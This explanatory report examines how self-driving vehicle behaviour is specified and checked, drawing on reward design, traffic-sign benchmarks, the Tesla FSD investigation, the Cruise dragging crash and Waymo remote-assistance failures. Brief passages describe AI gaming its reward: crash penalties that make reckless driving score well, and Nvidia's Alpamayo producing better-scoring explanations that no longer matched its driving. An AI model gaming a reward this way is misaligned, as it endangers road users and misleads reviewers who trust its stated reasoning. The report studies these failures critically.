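At that probability, a car makes about five safe crossings for each crash. Each crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so a car that crashes once every 110 metres scores as well as one that stays put, and a car that crashes slightly less often scores higher.

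The same paper sets a 60-second time limit at junctions with a blocked view. A car that never moves then loses 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, driving can score better than never moving even with fewer than two safe crossings per crash. Lengthening the limit to give the car more time to be careful would therefore reward more reckless driving.

The most cautious of the nine rewards breaks even at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of American 16- and 17-year-olds driving drunk, which implies that those teenagers crash about once every 2,000 kilometres. For the junction reward to break even at the drunk teenagers' rate, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10. Knox and colleagues put the same teenagers' risk when sober at a thirty-seventh of their risk when drunk, and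 matching that would take a penalty of 6.7 million points.

Five safe crossings per crash is indefensible in any unit, although kilometres are a harsh one for a task that consists only of crossing junctions, where crashes are concentrated. A small penalty is easier to defend on practical grounds, because the software crashes constantly early in training and, with a realistic penalty, may correctly learn that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with software that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

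It is less clear how to design a good reward. Even rewarding progress is awkward. If the reward is based on the share of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. One proposal is to express every outcome in money. American transport officials valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. This would at least force designers to state their trade-offs in a unit that outsiders understand.

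### Simpler rewards and learned judges

One response has been to drop most of the hints from the reward. CaRL, a planner from 2025, learned from a simple reward for completing its route, which left traffic signs barely covered. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) compared CaRL with other pre-trained planners in simulation. CaRL reached its destination most often, in 73.7% of scenes, but scored lowest, at 2.9%, for reaching it while obeying the relevant traffic sign.

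Nvidia found a similar problem with Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out a reason for each decision before it acts. After an imitation stage, Nvidia used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, the path, and the match between them. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that when Nvidia rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations scored better, but the paths became less accurate and matched the explanations less well. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have thought the car had improved.

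Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the company's driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, with feedback from a learned model called the Critic. Such a model can capture qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as how comfortable the braking feels. However, Knox and colleagues warn that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing what good driving is. The Critic, the simulator and the driving software are also based on the same model, so all three may miss the same problems.

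### How companies built their systems in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's model has three parts. A fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their properties. A slow part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The third part uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan the vehicle's path. Waymo first trains versions too large to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to copy them.

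Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. When the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains on it. This should gradually remove bad habits learned from humans, provided that the Critic flags them.

A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it enforces physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". The layer is itself AI-based, so it isn't simply a list of rules that an inspector could read. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, justified the extra safeguards by pointing out that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

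Tesla has gone further towards a single network. wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) summarises the case that Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, made in a post on October 25, 2025. The network takes in sensor data and outputs driving controls, and all of it is trained together. It uses only cameras, with no radar, lidar or high-definition maps, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Elluswamy gave the example of a car choosing between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. By training on human data, he wrote, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value", as quoted in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

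However, some explicit information is returning. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* that Tesla said in October 2026 it was building its own maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking, years after Elon Musk had called self-driving that depends on maps brittle. Authorities have already set the speed limit, so there is little to gain from having a network infer it from how fast people drive.

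Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, also uses end-to-end learning. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that this makes commercial sense because one general model can adapt quickly to each customer's vehicles, whereas building a separate network for each would overload the company. Nvidia's Alpamayo also learns to plan a path from camera images, but it writes out its reasons, which a reviewer can compare with what the car does.

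### Do learned planners obey traffic signs?

Smirnova and colleagues built the most direct test of whether planners obey traffic signs. They wrote programs to check compliance with 34 signs and placed the signs on road layouts from Moscow, producing 5,800 test scenes of 29 types. In each scene, the sign affects what the planner should do. In the routing scenes, for example, the sign forbids the shortest route to the destination. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

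| Planner | Success, averaged over the 29 types |
|---|---|
| Simple hand-written car-following rules (five versions) | 7.2–9.0% |
| CaRL | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2, trained by imitation | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 after further training on sign-obeying drives | 72.3% |
| CaRL with hand-written sign constraints added | 80.0% |

The low scores on this test show that a planner can drive competently by the usual measures and still ignore signs. Across the planners, the standard driving score had almost no relation to success on the test. The results don't show that learned planners are bad at following rules, because those planners had no explicit access to the rules and the hand-written car-following planners failed too.

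The retrained PlanT-2 broke the target sign's rule in only 3.4% of scenes. In most of its other failures, it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. To check that it was using the signs, the researchers hid each sign's meaning but left the physical plate in place. In a sample of 580 scenes, its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%.

The training drives came from planners that the researchers had forced to obey hand-written rules, such as braking hard before a stop line. The network then learned those rules from the drives. Good drives contain few examples of recovering from a mistake, so the researchers also re-rendered each training frame as if the car were a metre to one side and pointing 5 degrees off course.

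All the planners received perfect information about the signs, and each scene tested one main rule, so real streets would be harder. *DriveCombo* (2026) tests whether AI models can reason about several rules at once. Even with perfect information about the scene, the best of five planners in *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) completed only 35.91% of 220 simulated routes without a disqualifying infraction.

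To separate planning from perception, Look replaced only the planner in UniAD, an end-to-end research model. He gave 16 textbook planners the same imperfect view of the road that UniAD's learned planner received, in 436 simulated scenarios. Nine of the 16 scored higher than the learned planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. The learned planner hit the stationary car in 31 of the 80 scenarios that had one, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. Of the learned planner's 182 collisions with cars, 31 happened in scenarios where the best textbook planner completed the route, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause is unclear.

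This was a single model, and the textbook planners gained nothing against cars that steered at them. The scoring also didn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. On another benchmark, which does, planners that searched for their own path mostly did worse than those that followed the mapped route. A benchmark that ignores a rule can reward developers for building planners that break it, much as a faulty reward can train software to misbehave.

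### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the most widely used system built this way. Tesla classes it as level 2, so a human driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible for obeying the law.

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's software, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Two kinds of violation stood out. Some cars entered a junction against a red light, sometimes after stopping completely, and six of these cases ended in crashes. Others moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but NHTSA does not say how.

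Because a driver is supposed to step in, NHTSA is focusing on whether the car manoeuvres too suddenly for the driver to prevent it. In a follow-up request for information to Tesla, the agency says it will also assess how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (NHTSA, 2025).

The investigation appears to be still open in December 2026, and no upgrade, closure or resulting recall has come to light. Related complaints have continued. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a driver's report that a recent version failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly hit a train. NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, 2026). Unlike the supervised cars, the robotaxis use an ADS. The petition covers about 1,000 of them and rests on three videos, with no crashes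 reported.

The causes remain largely undisclosed. Some complainants said that the car displayed the wrong colour for the traffic light, which suggests a perception error. Others said only that it failed to stay stopped, which could result from a perception error, a bad learned habit or a mistaken prediction. Even a wrong colour on the display is not conclusive, because the car may not have acted on what the screen showed. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions limit what outsiders can learn from public crash records.

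### Brittle rules or a hidden specification?

Waymo argues both that larger models let data replace "brittle human priors" and that nobody can build trust with a black box. The first claim has some merit. Autoware's hand-written module gets stuck behind a car that has broken down in the middle of the lane. A network trained on data from thousands of people driving round such cars might get past without anyone having specified the case.

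But the same flexibility makes failures hard to diagnose. Elluswamy's car may enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and NHTSA is investigating cars that entered oncoming lanes when they should not have. In those cases, the network may have misread the road, or it may have learned from its examples to enter oncoming lanes in too many situations. NHTSA could object to the rolling-stop rule, which Tesla described in a recall report. But nobody can object to a learned rule until a car has acted on it, and even then the car's developers may not be able to find the rule.

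Written rules can also be hard to understand. Apollo has more than 1,100 adjustable parameters, and nobody noticed a conflict between two of Waymo's aims for buses until a new prediction exposed it. A checking layer has the same limits as any other rulebook. Four months after Waymo described its layer, one of its vehicles detected floodwater in San Antonio and drove into it, so the layer either had no rule against this or failed to apply it.

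The TrafficSignBench results support writing down settled rules, such as those on red lights, stop arms and direction of travel, and enforcing them as constraints on a learned planner. Adding constraints to CaRL helped more than general driving skill had. Learning is better suited to questions without an agreed answer, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, where a slightly wrong value usually does little harm.

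Companies could also make the learned part easier to judge without publishing it. They could use their own reward or critic to score a parked car, a safe trip and a crash, as Knox and colleagues did, and disclose how many kilometres a car must average per collision for driving to score higher than staying parked.

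## Deciding what the vehicle does when it is unsure or has crashed

Some situations will not fit a vehicle's rules, whether engineers write those rules or train them from examples. A sensor may fail, the traffic lights at a junction may go out, or the vehicle may hit something it cannot identify. The specification then needs a fallback, a response that is acceptable when the right one is unknown. Designers have roughly five options, and none of them is safe in every situation.

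| Fallback | When it helps | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The object is harmless, like a plastic bag | The vehicle drives into deep water |
| Slow down | A few more seconds will make the scene clearer | A current carries off a slow car too |
| Stop in the lane | The danger is ahead | A motorcyclist hits the vehicle from behind, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | The danger is the traffic behind | There is a pole, or a person, on the way to the kerb |
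| Ask a person | A human can interpret the scene better | The answer comes late or is wrong |

### Where to stop

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state, but this definition doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop. How far the risk can be reduced also depends on what the vehicle can still do. The hard shoulder is usually safer than a traffic lane, but a car that can no longer steer cannot get there.

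Cruise handled this by ranking faults according to how well the car could still drive. The ranking appears in engineering firm Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) released after the crash described below.

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then returns for repair |
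| 3 | Fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The last three responses end in a minimal risk condition. The scheme is sensible for faults, because a car that can barely drive shouldn't attempt a complicated manoeuvre. It is less useful for crashes, because a car that has just hit somebody may still work perfectly, and under this ranking it could carry on. Cruise therefore had a separate protocol for collisions.

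### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco. The light turned green and both set off. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Exponent reconstructed the next 12 seconds, counting from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

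| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is doing 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
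| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Its traction control activates because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts it in a degraded state and triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault in the Cruise car that could have contributed to the collision, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. People take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

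That comparison is less convincing for a computer. By Exponent's calculation, the car would have missed her if the software had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before contact, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. The software was tracking her and the Nissan, and its predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either path would cross the car's own, not what might happen if the two collided. The car sped up slightly. Exponent still writes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first collision. A rule to brake when someone is hit in the next lane would have had about two seconds to take effect, so this looks like a missing case in the specification.

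### The misread impact and the rule to pull over

When Cruise's software detected a collision, it estimated the severity from several measurements, including what the car had hit and on which side, and then selected a response. After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. In this collision, it instead carried out an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road.

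Just before contact, the woman was lying face down, mostly hidden from the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on. The sensors detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded her position incorrectly. Because of this perception error, it classed the impact as a side collision.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a proper stopping position. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misreading the impact.

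Neither error explains why the car was allowed to move after hitting a person. The software had classified her only intermittently, but this made no difference because the protocol treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user. The car moved because the protocol required it to pull over after a side impact with a vulnerable road user, at least at the severity the car had estimated. Cruise redacted most of the protocol, so outsiders cannot see how many other cases led to the same response.

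If another car scrapes a robotaxi's door, the robotaxi has good reason to pull over, because staying in the lane blocks traffic and risks a second collision. If a person is hurt, moving may be worse than blocking the lane. Suppose that moving while somebody is under the car or touching it is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane. By the reasoning used for braking thresholds, the car should move only if the probability that somebody is there is below about 0.1%. A side impact makes it less likely that the person is underneath, but hardly enough to bring the probability below that threshold, since someone who falls beside a car can end up in front of its rear wheel.

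So the protocol used the side of the impact as a proxy for whether the person was clear of the car. A better rule would have checked for the person directly. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera from the impact until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes had activated as the wheel went over her. Traction control activated two seconds into the pullover, but the car kept going for several more seconds and stopped only because its fault monitoring detected that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Nothing in the published account suggests that any rule treated these signals as evidence of a person under the car.

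Exponent calls the mistaken side-impact reading the root cause of the movement, and a correct reading would have prevented it. But for someone writing a specification, the rule that allowed the car to move deserves at least as much attention. Engineers can forbid the car to move until somebody has checked for a person pressed against it, even though they cannot guarantee that its sensors will locate one.

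Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on November 2, covers 950 driving systems. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so the chance of at least one such collision was about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. The collision that occurred is therefore consistent with the estimate, though it would have been unlikely at the lower rate.

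The remedy is an update to the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which both detected collisions and chose the response. According to the filing, the new software would have kept the car stationary on October 2. The filing doesn't specify whether Cruise improved how the software interprets impacts, changed the rule for responding to them, or did both.

Cruise staff showed officials a video of the crash the next day but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended the company's driverless permit on October 24.

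After a Waymo vehicle hit a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, a Waymo employee was involved before the vehicle moved again. The vehicle braked from 17 mph, hit the nine-year-old, who was crossing the road, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The child got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the employee, who was in Michigan, called 911 and only later directed the vehicle to move to the kerb. This was an easier case than the Cruise crash because the child was upright and in plain view. The Cruise car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, which was too short for anyone to intervene.

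### Asking a person for help

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle without steering it. It is useful because a human can often interpret in seconds a scene that the designers never thought of. But a level 4 vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself, so remote assistance can supplement this fallback but not replace it.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They oversaw some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 each, and half of the agents worked in the Philippines (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to the American centres and 250 to those abroad. A separate team in the United States dealt with crashes, and only that team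 could move a stopped vehicle (The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)).

One agent for every 43 vehicles is plenty if each vehicle rarely needs help and they don't all need it at once. But a power cut in San Francisco caused many vehicles to need help at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they successfully crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the vehicles sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the reply before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, when it had far fewer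 vehicles.

Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a fuller account. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the vehicles had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the vehicles' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and replies slowed. Some vehicles stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

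Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, they could not proceed without help. After more than 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the vehicle in the remaining cases. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and erratic human drivers, not just dark signals.

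*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the whole of the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

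The agency concedes it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the vehicles from those of the power cut, which by itself raised 911 calls by about 40%. It also believes its staff underreported the incidents because they had more urgent work. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended service, perhaps because the vehicles still had to get through dark junctions to leave the streets.

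### How a sensible rule fails across a fleet

Asking for help can be harmless when one vehicle does it but leave hundreds stuck when a whole fleet does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 800 vehicles share 20 agents, roughly Waymo's ratio, and each request takes an agent one minute. The agents can then answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day each vehicle asks for help once an hour, so the agents receive 800 requests an hour and are busy two-thirds of the time.

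Now suppose the power fails. Each moving vehicle meets 30 dark traffic signals an hour and sends the agents a request at about one in ten of them, which raises its total from one request an hour to four. If the agents still replied promptly, each vehicle would lose only four minutes an hour. But 800 vehicles would send 3,200 requests an hour, far more than the agents can answer.

The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a waiting vehicle sends no further requests. It grows until the vehicles still moving send exactly as many requests as the agents can answer. If *N* is the number of vehicles, *A* the number of answers per hour and *r* the number of requests per moving vehicle per hour, then

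$$N_{stuck} = N - \frac{A}{r} = 800 - \frac{1{,}200}{4} = 500$$

Five hundred vehicles are stuck at any moment, and they wait 25 minutes on average. More than 300 of them are stuck within the first 15 minutes.

| Change | Requests per moving vehicle per hour | Answers per hour | Vehicles stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1,200 | 500 |
| Twice as many agents | 4 | 2,400 | 200 |
| Ask at one dark signal in 100 | 1.3 | 1,200 | About 20 |

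In the model, doubling the staff still leaves a quarter of the fleet stuck, whereas having the vehicles send requests less often almost clears the queue. The model also shows how the problem could have gone unnoticed before. A local outage that affects 40 vehicles adds only 120 requests an hour, and the agents can handle another 400. Waymo found that its checks were effective in smaller outages. Tests of one or a few vehicles would also have gone well.

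Real queues are worse in one respect, because stuck vehicles get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular vehicles first. Working out which ones is difficult if the software and the agents treat each vehicle independently.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and can mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests. The calculation suggests that this is the right kind of repair, but it is specific to power cuts. An earthquake or a large fire could produce a surge of requests about debris, closed roads and crowds, with no equivalent marker. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A vehicle without a connection cannot send requests,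 so *A* in the formula is zero and every vehicle that waits for an answer is stuck.

Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet. Missy Cummings of George Mason University likewise argued that the outage showed that remote operations need to be regulated (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). The city has the stronger argument, because ambulance crews have no choice about sharing the road with a company's waiting cars.

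### A wrong answer in Austin

The answers in San Francisco came too late. On January 12, 2026, a vehicle in Austin received a wrong answer while the situation was still unfolding.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to the NTSB, the vehicle then sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

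Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied. Those four may have made it look as if traffic was free to go, but the NTSB has not explained the agent's answer. Its account is preliminary, and NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in April 2026. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has added a March 25 incident to the investigation, in which a Waymo vehicle passed another bus. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

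The vehicle drove on because of what a person told it, so repairing the priority order would not have helped. To a bystander, the failure looked just like the defect that had led to Waymo's recall a month earlier.

The question was poorly designed. It asked both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could be an answer to either. "No" could also mean that the agent couldn't see any signals, which is different from seeing that they were off. A better version would ask whether any red light was flashing or any stop arm was out, with "can't tell" as a third answer.

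The vehicle also gave the reply too much weight. Suppose its own cameras had put the probability of active signals at 90%, and that agents give the wrong answer 1% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.09$$

or a probability of about 8%. Nobody would accept a one-in-twelve chance of driving past children who are boarding a bus. Even an agent who is wrong only once in a thousand answers would leave a probability of nearly 1%. The real figure could be higher, because the agent relies on the vehicle's cameras, and glare or an obstruction that confuses the software can mislead the agent too.

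As with hand signals in the street, the vehicle can stay stopped on one person's word, but it should need further confirmation before it drives on, such as a second agent's agreement or its own observation that the stop arms have folded back.

Senator Markey's office investigated remote assistance at seven companies. It reports that all of them claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and says the Austin case casts doubt on this. Waymo could reply that its vehicle would still have braked for a child in the road. Under that defence, advice is dangerous only if it would lead to a collision the vehicle can foresee, which excludes a collision with a child hidden by the bus.

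### Writing the fallback down

Uber's software relied on an operator to handle emergencies but did not alert her when one began. Waymo's vehicles did request help, but a specification must also state what the vehicle does if no answer comes and which answers it may refuse. For the three situations in this section, the specification might read as follows.

| Situation | Question | Default without an answer | Answer to refuse |
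|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic signal | Is anyone directing traffic here? | After a short wait, treat the junction as a four-way stop; if that is impossible, park clear of it | "Go" while other vehicles are crossing |
| Stopped school bus | Is any red light flashing or any stop arm out? | Stay stopped | "No" while the vehicle's own cameras show a stop arm |
| Impact with a person or an unidentified object | Where is the person, and are they clear of the car? | Stay still with the hazard lights on | "Move" before anyone has located the person |

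No single default, such as "when unsure, ask and wait", suits every situation. Waiting is right beside a school bus, because the bus will soon leave and a few minutes' delay does little harm. But a vehicle should not wait at a traffic signal that has gone dark, because the power may be off all night and every other vehicle in the fleet may be waiting too.

A vehicle that can refuse answers could also block the street indefinitely, for example if its software mistakes a roadside sign for a stop arm and ignores every "No". The specification therefore needs to define the next step after a refusal, perhaps asking a second agent with a wider view, and give somebody the authority to overrule the software. It also needs an hourly limit on requests from the whole fleet, and a rule for which questions the vehicles drop first when they reach that limit.

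A rule that the car must stay still after an impact also needs exceptions. Stopping on a railway crossing or beside a burning vehicle may endanger both the passengers and the injured person. Designers could let the car move in these cases if its cameras show that the person is clear of it. If the cameras don't show this, the car could kill the person underneath by moving, or everyone by staying. It can then help most by alerting the emergency services immediately and giving them its exact location.

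## Testing the specification before release

Suppose a Cruise engineer had tested the collision protocol before October 2023 by simulating a side impact with a pedestrian. The car would have pulled over, as the protocol required, and the engineer would have recorded a pass. The test would have been sound, but it could not have shown that a car should stay still after hitting somebody.

Verification checks whether the vehicle does what its specification requires. The expected result of each test comes from the specification, so verification cannot expose a mistake there. Validation checks whether the specification requires what people want, so it has to be judged against something else, such as the law, a careful driver's behaviour, the harm that results, or the opinion of the people affected.

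*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the University of York that includes both checks. Developers break each safety requirement down in tiers, from the whole vehicle to its subsystems and components. At each tier, they validate that the detailed requirements keep the intent of the ones above, and later verify that the finished system meets them. The York team accepts that some of the intent will always remain implicit. For example, Cruise presumably wanted its cars to do no further harm to anyone they had hit, but the rule to pull over after a side impact did not keep that intent.

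### Unsafe commands

Engineers can look for such mistakes before anyone has written code. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the commands a system can give rather than the parts that can break. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls the vehicle and what information each controller receives. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. For the command "proceed from a stop", most of the answers come from earlier crashes and jams.

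| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The planner does not give it | The vehicle waits at a dark traffic signal and blocks an ambulance |
| The planner gives it in the wrong situation | The vehicle sets off while a school bus has its stop arm out |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The vehicle sets off before anyone has located the pedestrian it hit |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The vehicle stops again on a railway crossing, or keeps pulling over with a person underneath |

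The analysts next work out why the planner might give each unsafe command. In the school bus example, the cameras might miss the stop arm, or the software might mistake the bus for a city bus. The software might also detect the arm but give another goal priority, or a remote agent might wrongly report that the signals are off. Waymo's vehicles passed school buses for both of the last two reasons within four months.

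Each entry in the table becomes a requirement, such as "never set off past a school bus while its stop arm is out". This requirement applies whatever causes the planner to move, so it would have covered Waymo's conflict between two aims without anyone having to predict it. But STPA does not resolve conflicts between requirements. If an ambulance comes up behind a vehicle that has stopped for a school bus, one requirement may be to move and another to stay. STPA also does not estimate how often any event will happen, and it misses situations the analysts do not think of, such as a pickup being towed at an angle.

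### Scenario libraries and automated search

A scenario library is a collection of traffic situations, each with adjustable details and a criterion for passing. Engineers run most of these scenarios in simulation because, according to Hawkins and colleagues, simulation can start before the vehicle exists, it can stage events that are rare or too dangerous to try, and each run is cheap. Its weakness is that someone has to justify the claim that it resembles the real world. Using real sensor recordings or real components in the simulation helps.

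They also want developers to justify how much their tests cover. The tests should include every safety requirement, a wide enough range of conditions and combinations of conditions in the operational design domain, the expected driving situations, and improbable events that could cause serious harm. A test library can still miss whatever its criteria leave out, just as the standard driving score left out traffic signs.

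Testers cannot run every version of even one scenario. A cut-in with six adjustable details and ten possible values for each has a million versions. Automated search reduces the work by scoring how close each run came to breaking a rule, then changing the details of the closest runs. Suppose the rule is that a car returning to its lane must leave a gap of at least 9 metres. A run with a 10-metre gap is closer to breaking the rule than one with a 15-metre gap, so the search alters the speeds and distances in the 10-metre run until the gap falls below 9 metres.

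If the right minimum was 22 metres, this search will never report the 10-metre gap as a problem. To find a bad rule, engineers have to search for something other than rule-breaking, such as a run in which the vehicle obeys every rule but somebody still gets hurt, or the vehicle never reaches its destination. The physical limit that *ScenePilot* uses and the braking replay from the study of responsibility in simulated crashes can both expose a crash that the vehicle's rules permitted.

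A search result doesn't identify the cause, so engineers still have to change one thing at a time to find it, as Feng and colleagues did.

### Proof

Testing covers only a sample of situations, whereas formal verification can prove that a property holds in every situation a mathematical model allows. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this avoids the problem of coverage, but it requires a property that captures the intent of the safety requirement and a model that resembles the vehicle and its surroundings closely enough. They recommend using formal verification cautiously and in combination with testing.

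A proof checker does not test whether a proof's assumptions are true. Koopman and colleagues had to think about real brakes and roads to find that one of the assumptions behind the RSS following distance could fail. Proof is most useful for narrow properties that people already agree on. For example, engineers could prove that no combination of penalties in the planner makes the vehicle set off while its software registers a school bus's extended stop arm, but they could not prove that the software will register the arm.

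### Run-time monitors

Engineers can check the same rules while a vehicle drives. Harper and colleagues derived overtaking checks from the Highway Code and ran them in a database that stores the positions of the vehicle, other road users and the lanes at each time step. Queries compare these records with the rules and return a pass or a fail. They designed the database to work both with a simulator and inside a vehicle, where it takes data from the sensors.

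The four types of check cover what must be true at all times, at a particular moment, before that moment and after it. For example, one check might require a car's indicator to have been on for the 5 seconds before the car crosses into a motorway exit lane. Another might require a car to enter the exit lane within a set time after it starts indicating.

A monitor cannot evaluate that last check until the time has run out, so it can record a failure but not prevent it. If the vehicle's sensors miss a stop arm, a monitor that uses the same data will report that the vehicle drove correctly. A vehicle can also pass every check and still do something foolish. Harper and colleagues suggest that a vehicle that satisfies every rule expected of a human driver should be acceptable, "or at least legal". "Legal" is easier to defend, because the law leaves much of what drivers do about floodwater to common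 sense.

### Comparison with a careful driver

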